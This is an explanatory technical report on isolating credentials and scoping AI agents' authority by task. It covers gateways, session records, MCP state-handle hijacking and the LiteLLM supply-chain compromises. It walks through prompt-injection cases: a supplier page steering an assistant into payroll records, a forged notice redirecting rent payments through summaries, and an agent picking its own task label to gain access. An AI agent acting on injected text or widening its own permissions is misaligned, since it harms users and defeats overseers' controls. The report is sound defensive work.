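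Other designs store or issue credentials more narrowly. Solace, which makes a platform for running agents, keeps credentials separate for each agent, user and tool. A research agent could not use a payroll connection that the same user had set up for a payroll agent, but the payroll agent could still use it in any later task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues a new short-lived token whenever one agent hands work to another. The broker limits the token to that sub-task, binds it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call against it. This comes much closer to separating credentials by task, provided that somebody describes the sub-task correctly.

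### A test of one vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether injection keeps a credential out of reach. They work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault. Code that an agent runs there receives a list of connectors, each for one outside service, and the vault adds a service's credential only to requests for that service's address.

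On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments inside the sandbox where such code runs, each with a single connector. With the GitHub connector, the code requested the account's details without supplying a credential, and the request succeeded. The code then searched where an attacker would, but found no credential in 20 environment variables or 12 common file locations. Three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, returned no credential, so the vault had not attached one to those requests. OpenAI's API rejected a call because it lacked authentication. All 16 probes ended as the team had specified in advance.

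The second connector, for an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, did not expose its key, but it also did not work. The vault put the key in a header, and the service required it in the web address.

The sixteen probes are only a functional check of one installation, as Kenney and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test redirects, browser tools or OAuth token renewal, or examine how the vault encrypts its contents. The probes were fixed in advance, so no model chose a request after reading hostile text. The results support the claim that code in this sandbox could not readily find the credential, but provide no evidence on how often an agent would misuse a connector.

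Kenney and colleagues estimated that risk by scoring eight threats from 1 to 25, with and without the vault. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too much access fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete files can still delete them when the vault sends it. These scores are the judgments of the vault's makers, but they changed in the direction one would expect.

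Each experiment could use only the connector on its list. A company could limit access by task if it wrote a new list for each one, though each connector might still allow more access than the task needs.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

If an agent's calls all arrive under its user's name, nobody can later tell the user's actions from the agent's. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a company's production gateway that records both. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way of connecting agents to tools. The gateway sits in front of dozens of the company's MCP servers, the programs that offer those tools.

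When a user logs in directly, the gateway keeps the resulting token and gives the client an opaque session handle to send with later calls. When an agent acts for the user, the company's login system issues a delegated token in two steps. The agent first gets a token that identifies the user and is addressed to the agent's own application. It then exchanges this for a second token, addressed to the gateway, whose "sub" field names the user and whose "act" field names the agent. If the agent passes the work to another agent, a further exchange adds a level inside "act". The login system signs the whole token, so no agent can remove itself from the chain.

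Some tools run under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If the gateway used that account for anyone who could reach the tool, they would gain all of the account's privileges, much as users of Tymshare's compiler could write to the billing file. The gateway therefore first checks whether the user may act through the account, and it logs both the user and the account. Scheduled jobs that run with no user present can't obtain a user's token.

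Kumar and colleagues describe their experience but give no measurements. They say that when a security review required a record of what every agent had done for every user in the past month, the company could get it with one query of the gateway's log. They also say that the gateway lets the company end a departing employee's access centrally, instead of having to contact every server team as before.

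Neither name in the token identifies the task. Monday's correction and Tuesday's summary would produce delegated tokens with the same user in "sub" and the same assistant in "act". The log would show that the assistant opened a payroll record for the user on Tuesday, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the user had wanted it to. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no type of credential is sufficient alone, and that a strong agent identity needs, among other things, structured claims about the task's limits.

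### Accounts that belong to a channel

Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that adds the Claude model to a team's Slack channels, works in those channels through its own accounts instead of the users'. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that no single person's permissions would be right, because several people may direct the agent in one conversation and it may carry out scheduled work long after they have logged off. An administrator gives Claude an account in each system and decides which channels can use it. Each private channel has a separate identity, while the public channels of a workspace share one. In direct messages, Claude still uses the individual user's accounts.

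Anthropic also keeps credentials outside the agent. It runs each Slack thread in its own sandbox, which holds no credentials, and sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy. If a request matches a rule for a stored credential, the proxy adds that credential. If it matches no such rule but goes to a host on the administrator's allowed list, the proxy forwards it without a credential. The proxy blocks all other requests. Administrators can also limit a credential to one path on a site or to read-only requests, even if the service would accept more.

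With this arrangement, Ben could not use Anna's payroll login, because she would never have given it to the channel. But if an administrator had connected payroll to the channel, Ben could ask for the salary figures and get them. Anthropic acknowledges this effect, giving the example of a channel member who has no access to a code repository but can have Claude read it. It says administrators can set each channel's access to suit its least privileged member. But it also reports that the teams that benefit most give Claude generous access from the start, which encourages administrators to allow more. Anthropic sells the product, so it has a commercial reason to say this.

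A channel with one narrow purpose is a better boundary than a whole user account, but it is still broader than a single task. When a thread goes quiet, Anthropic deletes its sandbox and any files that existed only there, but the channel keeps its connections, and the next thread starts with all of them. In the finance channel, a request to summarise a supplier's page would run with the same payroll access as a request to correct a record. Anthropic plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access, and to add a check that the person asking is also allowed to do what they ask. That check would stop Ben, but it would let Tuesday's payroll request through because the user is allowed to read the record.

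## How a gateway can track sessions and tasks

A gateway that finds stored tokens by user and service alone gives Tuesday's page summary the same access as Monday's payroll correction. To treat the two differently, it needs a record of each task and a way to match every request to the right record. This record is the gateway session. For Monday's correction, it might contain the following:

| Field | Monday's value | Where the gateway gets it |
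|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | A long random string | Its own random generator |
| Verified user | The employee who asked for the correction | A signed message or a login token |
| Agent instance | The copy of the assistant that started at 10:00 | A certificate that only this copy holds |
| Task | Correct one payroll record | The user's request |
| Grant | Open and edit record 118 | Approval by the user or an administrator |
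| Start | 10:00 | Its own clock |
| Expiry | 11:00 | Company policy |
| Last verified user message | The request for the correction | Its check of the message's signature |
| Status | Active | Its own updates |

None of these values comes from the agent's description of what it is doing. If the agent could write its own task or grant, hostile text on a page could cause the agent to change them.

With a grant in the record, the authority usable through the gateway during task t becomes

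C(t) = G(t) ∩ P(u) ∩ (A(u, r₁) ∪ … ∪ A(u, rₙ))

where P(u) is again what the policy allows the user and each A(u, r) is what the stored token for one service allows. The result can't exceed G(t), however many services the user has connected, so task separation holds for everything that passes through the gateway. But this assumes that the gateway matches each request to the right record. If the agent could choose among all the records open for its user, it could use any of their grants, and C(t) would again grow with every open task.

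### From opening to revocation

The user, not the agent, should open a session. The user sends the gateway a request with proof of identity. The gateway checks the proof, confirms that the grant doesn't exceed the user's permissions, and creates the record. It must also establish which running copy of the agent will do the work. In Hartman's draft, separate identity software inspects the machine and the agent's process, then issues a certificate whose name contains the user and the agent session. The draft's certificates last one hour by default and can't be renewed, so an agent that needs longer must pass the inspection again.

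For each call the agent makes, the gateway then checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to the agent instance in the record
2. the record is active and has not expired
3. the call refers to the last verified user message
4. the grant covers this action on this resource, and the user's policy still allows it
5. any limit on the number of calls has not run out.

The gateway adds the stored credential and forwards the request only after this check. It must read the record again for each request, because a gateway running on several servers that each cache the status for a minute may keep accepting calls for a minute after somebody closes the session.

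Handling a change of task is harder, because a new message from the user may continue the old task or start another. To keep tasks separate, the gateway has to close or suspend the old record and open a new one. Adding the new permissions to the existing record would be simpler, but it would leave the old ones in place. The agent shouldn't decide whether the task has changed, since a manipulated agent could claim that the task with more permissions was still running. Instead, the user could press a button to mark the change, or the gateway could work out a new grant for every message.

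Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of never changing the grant in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. They used Progent, a system in which a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls. In 60 sessions with two requests each, the agent completed the second task 7 times when Progent kept the list from the first request, and 41 times when it wrote a new list for each request. A gateway that misses a change of task will therefore block much legitimate work, and its owner will be tempted to make every grant broad.

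The gateway can close a task when the user or the agent reports that it is over, or when it reaches its expiry time. It is safe to let the agent trigger this because closing only takes authority away, so a manipulated agent could at worst interrupt its own work. The gateway should first mark the record closed so that no new call gets in, then log out of the services, revoke any tokens it obtained for the task and delete its copies. If it logged out first, a call that arrived a moment later might start a new login.

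Revocation happens when a person or program forces a record to close, perhaps because a user has left the company or a monitor has raised an alarm. The gateway must check that the person or program has the right to revoke, and must not reopen the record afterwards. Hartman's broker keeps a lease, an entry with an end time, for every token it issues, so that it can find and revoke them all at once. Revocation can't recall a request that has already reached the payroll site.

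### Why the session identifier must not be a credential

The agent has to send an identifier with each call so that the gateway can find the record. If that identifier were enough on its own, it would be a bearer credential, and anyone who found it in a log could continue the session. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe silently refreshes the token behind each session handle when the token expires. If such a gateway checked only the handle, a thief could keep using it after the original token had expired.

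MCP, the common protocol between agents and tools, used to have its own sessions. A server issued an identifier when a client connected, and the client sent it with every later request in a header called Mcp-Session-Id. The version dated 28 July 2026 removed both the header and the session, mainly so that any copy of a server could answer any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate. That version is still current, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, sets a target of 30 March 2027 for the next one.

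*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed the handles that replaced the session. A server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, such as the number of a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The protocol's maintainers consider it an advantage that the model can see the handle, since the model can reason about it and use it with several tools. This visibility also puts the handle in the model's context, and from there in the transcripts and notes where passwords already turn up.

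The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the resulting attack state handle hijacking. An attacker obtains or guesses a handle, calls the server's tools with it, and reaches another user's data because the server never checks whose handle it is. The document says servers "MUST NOT treat possession of a state handle as authentication". They should make handles random, let them expire, and store each one under a user identity taken from the verified token, so that a different user who presents the handle gets nothing. Descope, which sells login software, says the older rule for session identifiers was almost the same. It worries that developers will now overlook the rule, because a handle such as a basket number looks like business data and each server's own code creates it.

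If the gateway stored handles only by user, the assistant could save Monday's handle in a note and use it on Tuesday, because the user check would still pass. To keep the two days' tasks separate, the gateway would also need to store each handle under its task and check that the agent instance presenting it belongs to that task.

In the July version, each request now names its method and tool in headers, and a server must reject the request if the headers and the body disagree. A gateway can therefore tell an edit from a read without opening the body, but it will usually have to read the body to tell record 118 from record 119.

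### aiAuthZ: tying each call to a person's message

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a working gateway that keeps much of this record. (It is a preprint from July by a single author, who has released the code.) Each user has a secret key, which the gateway also holds, and the protocol runs as follows:

1. The user's software signs every message with the key. The signature covers the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message, a nonce (a random value for use only once) and the time.
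2. The gateway accepts the message only if its time falls within a window, 300 seconds by default, the signature matches and the nonce is new.
3. The first verified message binds the session to its sender. If another user sends a message into the same session, the gateway rejects it.
4. Each verified message replaces the previous one as the session's active message, for a limited time.
5. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the active message. The gateway looks up that message's sender and applies that person's policy on tools, arguments and call rates.

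The agent's software has its own token, which is never treated as a user's. Writing on a page that the owner has approved an action can't produce a signature. The scheme also works for the shared assistant in the chat channel. Ben could not ask about salaries in a session bound to Anna, and his own policy would apply in a session bound to him.

Kodathala first tested how often models refuse without a gateway. He ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios five times each, and counted a scenario as a failure if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Among the 14 models that completed the set, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half. The gateway blocked every dangerous call, and each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

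That result is weaker than it sounds. The caller in every scenario was someone other than the owner, and the policy barred such callers from the tools the attacks needed. Kodathala acknowledges that it is unsurprising for a policy to deny what it prohibits. The test does show that the outcome no longer varied with the model.

A second test used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, with two models and 20 attacked runs per condition. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so the gateway made results worse overall on these tasks. A list of known payees stopped the calls, rather than the signatures, because the injected text acted under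 the same user as the real task.

Better evidence for the signatures comes from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents in a live environment. Nine of its eleven cases concern authorization or excessive use of resources. Kodathala reconstructed these nine and compared his full design with two reduced versions. The full design blocked all nine, a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four, and a version that only passed along delegation tokens blocked none. In the five cases that the argument checks missed, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool the owner needs, such as the command line. A gateway that can't identify the requester has to allow that tool for everybody or for nobody. The evidence is limited because five cases is a small sample and the reduced versions imitate other people's systems without running their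 code.

The protocol binds calls to a user, not to a task. When text on the supplier's page leads the assistant to call payroll on Tuesday, the gateway approves the call because it carries the right session and the identifier of the user's signed request, and the user is allowed to read payroll. Kodathala acknowledges this limit: when injected text triggers an action under the active user's own authority, only that user's policy constrains it.

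### The payroll example with a task field

Adding the task and its grant closes that gap, provided the grant is right. For websites, the gateway can also keep a separate cookie store for each record. When the payroll site sends its login cookie on Monday, the gateway removes it from the response, puts it in Monday's store and adds it only to requests that belong to Monday's record. The two days would then go like this:

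| Time | Request | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:02 | Open payroll record 118 | Allow, with the cookie from Monday's store |
| Monday 10:05 | Save the correction to record 118 | Allow, with the same cookie |
| Monday 10:06 | Open record 119 | Refuse: the grant covers only record 118 |
| Monday 10:10 | Close the session | Log out of the payroll site and delete Monday's store |
| Tuesday 9:03 | Fetch the supplier's page | Allow, without a cookie |
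| Tuesday 9:04 | Open record 118, as the page instructs | Refuse: Tuesday's grant does not include payroll |
| Tuesday 9:05 | Open record 118, using Monday's session identifier | Refuse: that session is closed |

Only the grant blocks the request at 10:06, since Monday's cookie would open every record. At 9:04 on Tuesday there are two barriers, the grant and the task's empty cookie store. Even if somebody had mistakenly included payroll in Tuesday's grant, the assistant would reach a login page. An investigator could also see from the log, but not from the delegated tokens, that the assistant tried to open a payroll record during a task about a supplier's web page.

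If nobody had reported the end of Monday's task and the new task began at 10:30 the same day, the old record would stay active until 11:00, so its status would not stop the assistant from using the old identifier. If the company started a new copy of the assistant for each task and gave it a new certificate, the gateway could still reject the old identifier because the agent instance would not match the old record. If one long-running copy handled all tasks, the gateway would have to close the old record as soon as the new one opened.

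Single sign-on can undo the separation of cookies between tasks. A company's login system sets its own cookie and uses it to log the employee in to other sites without asking again. If all tasks share that cookie, the payroll site can send another task's browser to the login system and get a new login within a second. The login system's cookie therefore belongs in each task's separate store too, and the user has to sign in once for each task that needs it. Some sites keep login tokens in the browser's own storage instead of a cookie. For those sites, each task needs a separate browser profile, which somebody must delete afterwards.

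### Parallel tasks

Closing the old record when a new one opens doesn't work if the user wants both tasks to run at once. A gateway might instead keep a setting for "the current task" and apply it to whatever arrives. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, warns against this kind of hidden setting. If two runs each set a current environment, the result depends on which one did so last, and that can happen even on a single server. Its remedy is an explicit parameter in every request. (The forwarding rule that reached the real mailbox in Wu and colleagues' experiment resulted from the same fault, since the request did not name a mailbox.)

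For a gateway, the explicit parameter is the session identifier, and the certificate shows whether the sender may use it. aiAuthZ allows only one active message per session, so parallel work needs separate sessions. If the user sent a second request in the same session while the first was still running, calls carrying the first message's identifier would fail. If the software switched to the new identifier for all its calls, the first task's work would continue under the second message.

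Even if the gateway keeps separate records for two tasks, a model that handles both in one conversation can read data under one task's grant and write it under the other's, and the gateway may allow both calls. Parallel tasks therefore need separate conversations as well as separate gateway sessions, or a check on where each piece of data came from.

MCP's maintainers faced a smaller version of the problem. The protocol has a feature, also called tasks, for calls that take a long time. The maintainers removed the command for listing these tasks because, without sessions, a server could not safely decide which ones a given caller should see.

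### Sub-agents

When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs its own record, linked to the parent's, with a grant no wider and an expiry time no later than the parent's. Closing or revoking the parent's record must also close or revoke every record below it. AgentCap's tokens follow similar rules, but a gateway must also make all sub-agents draw on the parent's count. Otherwise, if a task allows one payment and the agent starts three sub-agents, each with permission to make one payment, they could make three payments.

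In a sub-agent's record, the field for the last verified user message should point to the message from the person who started the parent agent's task. In Claude Code, a sub-agent starts as a new session, and the parent writes its first "user" message. Fei and colleagues found this in all 78 sub-agent transcripts they had. If a gateway treated that message as the user's words, a manipulated parent could write its own permissions, so the gateway should treat it as ordinary text.

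### Retries and durable authorization state

Suppose the gateway forwards a payment, the connection breaks before the bank's reply arrives, and the agent tries again. The gateway must tell whether this is a retry or a second payment. It can't rely on the agent's reference numbers, because the model in Zheng and colleagues' tests made up a new one after every restore.

The gateway can solve this with durable authorization state: a lasting record, outside the agent, of which approvals the agent has used and with what result. It gives each approval its own identifier when the user grants it, then handles the payment in this order:

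1. Before forwarding the request, it stores the approval's identifier and the exact payment, marked as sent.
2. When the bank replies, it stores the result.
3. If the agent asks for the same payment again under that approval, the gateway returns the stored result and sends nothing to the bank.
4. If the entry is marked as sent but has no result, the gateway asks the bank or the user what happened before doing anything else.

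This is safe because the gateway writes the entry before it sends the request. If it wrote the entry afterwards, it could crash in between and have no record of a payment that the bank had made. An agent that returns to a checkpoint can't reuse an approval, because the gateway's record does not go back with it. Restoring the gateway itself from a backup would make used approvals valid again, as happened with the single-use tokens in Vault, so an administrator should cancel all open sessions after such a restore.

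aiAuthZ only partly provides this. Its nonces stop anyone from submitting the same user message twice, provided that all the gateway's processes share one store of nonces. But nothing limits how many calls the agent can make while a message is active, except the rate limit on each tool. A duplicate payment within that limit would pass.

Each entry must last at least until the approval whose use it records expires. If an approval were valid for a week but its entry lasted only a day, the agent could use the approval again on the second day. In a reference design for MCP servers, the Agentic AI Foundation lets replay records expire along with their handles, and notes that they are not a permanent business ledger. This is sound as long as the approval has also expired by then.

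In the July version of MCP, clients routinely repeat some calls. When a server needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call, it returns a question and a block of saved state. The client then sends the original call again with the answer and the state. In the announcement's example, the user confirms the deletion of three files, and the state is only an encoded list of those files. A server that accepted the returned list without checking it against a signature or its own copy would delete whatever files the client had put there. A gateway that counts calls has to recognise the second request as the completion of the first.

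### Summaries that pass for the user's words

A gateway that works out the grant from the user's messages must know which messages the user wrote. This is harder in long conversations because the agent's software compacts them. When a transcript nears the limit of what the model can read, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In every one, the software added the summary as a user message.

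Progent derives its list of permitted calls from the latest user message. After compaction, that message contains a model's account of everything the agent has read, including text from strangers. To find out what this does to a grant, the researchers ran sessions with two requests:

1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account as plain information.
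2. The software compacts the conversation.
3. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

When GPT-4o wrote the list of permitted calls from the summary, the list allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. With the newer GPT-5.5, the share was 59%. When either model worked from the user's own two messages, the list never allowed payment to that account. In 80 further runs, an agent paid the attacker 33 times under the list from the summary.

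The models that wrote the summaries had nothing to flag in the notice, because the attacker's account number looked like any other. When the attacker planted an instruction instead, two recent models flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details.

Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that sees only the text. Let p_L be the probability that the system allows an account from a genuine notice, and p_A the probability that it allows one from a forged notice. Then

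p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, which is 0 if the cases are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The proof is short. For each text, the system allows the account with some probability between 0 and 1. Both p_L and p_A are averages of that probability, one over each distribution, and two such averages cannot differ by more than the distributions do. If the distance is 0.1 and the system honours 95% of genuine notices, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. A better prompt for the summary cannot change that.

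Their remedy gives the agent and the authorization system different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the authorization system receives only the user's messages, word for word. Each message gets a cryptographic tag when it arrives, a further tag fixes the order of the messages, and a count shows that none is missing. Without the count, an attacker could drop a later message such as "don't send that payment after all" without being detected. If any check fails, the system permits nothing.

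In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs without this protection, the attacker appeared in 18 lists and seven attacks succeeded. With it, the attacker appeared in no lists, and no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. In a variant where the agent also worked only from the user's messages, it completed 26 tasks, against 27 without any compaction. One attack succeeded in that variant, but it had also succeeded without compaction. The researchers then tried eight ways of tampering with the stored messages in 608 trials, and none got a foreign message through. They tested the method on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built it into a commercial agent.

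The study implies that a gateway should keep all the user's messages for a task, in order, rather than only the last verified one. When Progent was given only the request to pay the rent, without the earlier message that gave the landlord's account, it did not restrict the recipient in any session. A gateway that receives signed messages directly, as aiAuthZ does, can keep the full record because compaction happens on the agent's side and does not affect the gateway's copy. Fei and colleagues note that their tags are unnecessary where the agent cannot write to the store.

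OpenAI made a simpler change on 15 October 2026, when the reviewer in Codex that checks risky actions began attributing summaries to the assistant instead of the user. The researchers tested both versions with saved summaries they had altered to claim that the user wanted the next payment to go to the attacker. The old version approved 5 of 33 of these payments, and the new one approved none. But a filter the researchers built on the same principle accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied into a file the agent could write to.

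Neither approach settles how to handle requests that leave the details to a document. If someone writes "pay the rent to the account in the landlord's notice", that request authorizes whatever account the notice contains. With unaltered summaries, both versions of the Codex reviewer approved the attacker's payment in 2 of 33 such cases, and in none of 18 where the user had not deferred to the notice. To do better, a gateway would need proof that the notice came from the landlord.

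## What must still be trusted

On Tuesday the gateway refuses the assistant's request for payroll record 118 because the grant for that day's task does not include payroll. The refusal protects the record only if the gateway runs the code its owner thinks it runs, the assistant has no other way to reach the payroll site, and somebody labelled the task correctly. It also matters whether the policy matches what the user meant, whether the payroll site ends the session at logout, and what the assistant still remembers from Monday.

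### The gateway is intact

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies use to send requests to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it often holds API keys for many of them. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of it. Hartman cites the March compromise as the real-world reason for his broker.

The March attack began with a different program. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the account of LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer:

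1. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy and did not fix which version of it to use.
2. Attackers had already compromised Trivy. The tampered scanner ran in an environment that it shared with every other build step.
3. The environment variables there included the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM's releases, and the scanner could read them.
4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.

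According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the two versions searched a machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent what they found to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Customers who ran the official container image were not affected, because that image specifies the exact version of each component.

First-hand accounts disagree about the scale. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, taken from PyPI's public download data. On PyPI's timeline, a user first reported the malware 79 minutes after the upload, but by LiteLLM's account the packages were already gone by then. PyPI's timeline deserves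 more weight because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. All the download counts probably exceed the number of victims, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly.

Hartman writes that the campaign stole more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI gives those figures. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive from the attack to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. The count of about 2,500 organisations has better support, but Hartman's numbers may still be right, because one organisation can have thousands of identities and the campaign also hit other software.

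The March attack is also a weaker example than Hartman suggests of what happens when a gateway concentrates credentials in one process. The malicious package stole whatever it found on any machine that installed it, including laptops that ran no gateway, and gateways on the official image were safe.

The second attack, on 21 October, is closer to his case. This time the official container images carried the malware too, and it tried to extract stored credentials from the gateway's database. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's root-cause analysis. LiteLLM ran an experimental platform for agents, which proposed code changes using a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository. On 27 May somebody committed the platform's master key to a public repository. The team flagged the exposed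 keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to take the owner's token, and from there obtained the tokens of two engineers.

LiteLLM used to require one specially protected account to approve each release. Earlier in the week of the attack, it had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish a release together. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. LiteLLM first gave a different description of how the attacker got in, and later called parts of that description inaccurate or incomplete. An agent platform had kept a login with far more access than its work required, and the key to that platform still worked four and a half months after it became public.

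LiteLLM acknowledges that its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. The company had started signing its container images after March, but a signature shows only which system produced a release, not whether the owner was in control of that system.

A compromise of the credential delivery point is the only threat to his broker that Hartman rates critical, his highest rating. This component must read a real credential to issue a short-lived token from it, so an attacker who runs code there can copy credentials as they pass through. Hartman has the component erase each credential from memory immediately after use and run without a command line on a restricted network, but he concedes that he cannot remove the exposure at the moment of issue. A gateway that injects credentials is even more exposed because it handles the real credential on every call.

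An attacker who controls a session-tracking gateway can rewrite its records, for example by reopening Monday's session or adding payroll to Tuesday's grant. In aiAuthZ, the gateway also holds the users' signing keys, so the attacker could forge their messages. For this reason, Hartman keeps the audit log in a separate system and links its entries by hashes so that a later change to one entry can be detected.

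The main defence for stored credentials is to keep them separate from the key that decrypts them. The gateway's database holds only an encrypted copy of the payroll token, and the decryption key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that decrypts data on request without releasing the key. When the gateway needs the token for a call, it sends the encrypted copy to the module and receives the readable token. Someone who steals the database or a backup gets no usable token. If the company keeps the decryption key in an environment variable on the gateway's machine, malware like LiteLLM's can take both the key and the encrypted token.

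Even with this separation, an attacker who controls the running gateway can ask the module to decrypt one token after another. The module can slow the attacker down by limiting the number of decryptions per hour. With a limit of 100 an hour, decrypting 2,000 stored tokens would take 20 hours, and the module's log would show an unusual load from the start.

A company can also wait before installing new versions. PyPI recommends a delay, giving three days as an example, so that others have time to find malware. All the malicious LiteLLM versions were off PyPI within three hours, so a three-day delay would have avoided both attacks. But security fixes also arrive three days late unless somebody exempts them, and LiteLLM has had urgent ones, including a fix for a hole in the code that checks callers' API keys.

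The gateway's logs need protection too. In March LiteLLM found that a custom content filter could cause the gateway to log request headers containing callers' API keys in plain text. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read the keys.

### Every request passes through it

The formula for the authority usable during a task covered only requests that pass through the gateway. Write B(t) for everything the agent can do during task t by some other route. The full authority is then

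C(t) = [G(t) ∩ P(u) ∩ (A(u, r₁) ∪ … ∪ A(u, rₙ))] ∪ B(t)

and the grant places no limit on B(t). To act on a service by another route, the agent needs a network path to the service and either a credential that it accepts or a connection that is already logged in. If the company removes the path, stray credentials are useless from the agent's machine. If it removes every stray credential and open login, the path leads only to a login page.

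Telling the agent to use the gateway removes neither. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents. It notes that security guidance in an agent's instruction files reaches only the model, so text the model reads later can override it. In all four agents, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes outside input, so an attacker who breaks into one can defeat the other. The paper recommends treating the model as an operating system treats a user. The system refuses to open a forbidden file whether the user chose to try or someone persuaded them to.

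A network rule provides this kind of check, since a firewall outside the agent's machine can block every connection except those to the gateway. The rule applies to every program on the machine, regardless of the model's output, and no text on a web page can change it. It also blocks traffic from a tool that accidentally ignores the setting that should route it through the gateway. Hartman takes this lesson from cloud access security brokers, which supervise employees' use of online services. There, enforcement by the network proved stronger than relying on software to route its own traffic to the broker. He also rules out any network path from the agent to the vault.

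Rules that limit internet access can still leave gaps. A developer's laptop often needs open access, and Hartman says such rules may not be practical on shared development machines without containers. A permitted destination might also pass traffic on to a forbidden one. He therefore recommends comparing the services' own logs with the gateway's. If the payroll site recorded 41 calls by the assistant on Tuesday and the gateway recorded 40, one call bypassed the gateway. This comparison finds a bypass only after it has happened, so a company that installs a gateway should also replace its old credentials, which may still be in environment files and keyrings.

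People also create bypasses. When a gateway fails, somebody will want to give the agents their keys back. Hartman requires the broker to issue no credentials while its policy service, vault or audit log is unavailable, because an attacker could otherwise get around the rules by causing an outage. He allows an emergency override that requires two people, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a mandatory review.

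### Somebody labels each task correctly

A gateway uses a request's task label to decide which grant applies, so a mislabeled request gets the wrong authority. The assistant keeps its payroll access if nobody marks the change from Monday's correction to Tuesday's summary, and it loses access halfway through its work if somebody marks a change that didn't happen.

Let g(ℓ) be the grant that the gateway applies under label ℓ, and let Λ be the set of labels that it accepts. When the user or the surrounding software sets the label, the usable authority is g(ℓ) for that one label. When the model sets it, the model can send any label in Λ, so the usable authority is

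C = ⋃ g(ℓ), over all ℓ in Λ

and the user's actual request no longer appears in the formula.

Suppose a company has defined eight kinds of task, including "payroll correction". While summarising the supplier's page, the assistant reads an instruction to open a payroll record, so it labels its next call "payroll correction". The gateway confirms that payroll corrections may open payroll records and allows the call. The policy check worked properly, but the model determined its own permissions by choosing the task label. The same thing could happen without an attacker if an assistant tried another label after a refusal and the call succeeded.

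The user knows best what the task is, and an attacker can't use hostile text to press a button in the user's own application. But a user who asks a second question in an open conversation will probably forget to declare a new task, and a job that runs overnight has no user present to declare one.

The surrounding software can label tasks using events that it observes itself, such as a new conversation, a ticket number or a job started by a scheduler. These labels require no effort from the user, but they are often too coarse, since one conversation can hold two tasks. The skill an agent has loaded is a poor predictor of what it will do because, as Pirch and colleagues note, the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context and the model. A scheduler's label is only as reliable as the schedule, since an agent that can edit the schedule can create a job with any label.

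The model notices changes of subject that a button or a scheduler would miss, and a gateway can use this safely if the model's label can only reduce authority. Let ℓᵤ be the label from the user or the software and ℓₘ the label from the model. The gateway then applies

C = g(ℓᵤ) ∩ g(ℓₘ)

If the model detects that the user has moved on from payroll to a web page, its label removes the payroll access that the user forgot to give up. If it falsely labels the task as a payroll correction, the intersection still contains nothing outside g(ℓᵤ). At worst, the assistant blocks its own work. Hartman's broker avoids the problem by not using the agent's account of its task, but it has no task label to enforce.

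### The policy matches what the user meant

Monday's grant allows the assistant to open and edit record 118. If the user meant the assistant to change only the employee's bank account number, the grant is still too wide, because it also lets the assistant change the salary in the same record. The gateway enforces the policy as written, and people write policies in terms of the actions a service offers.

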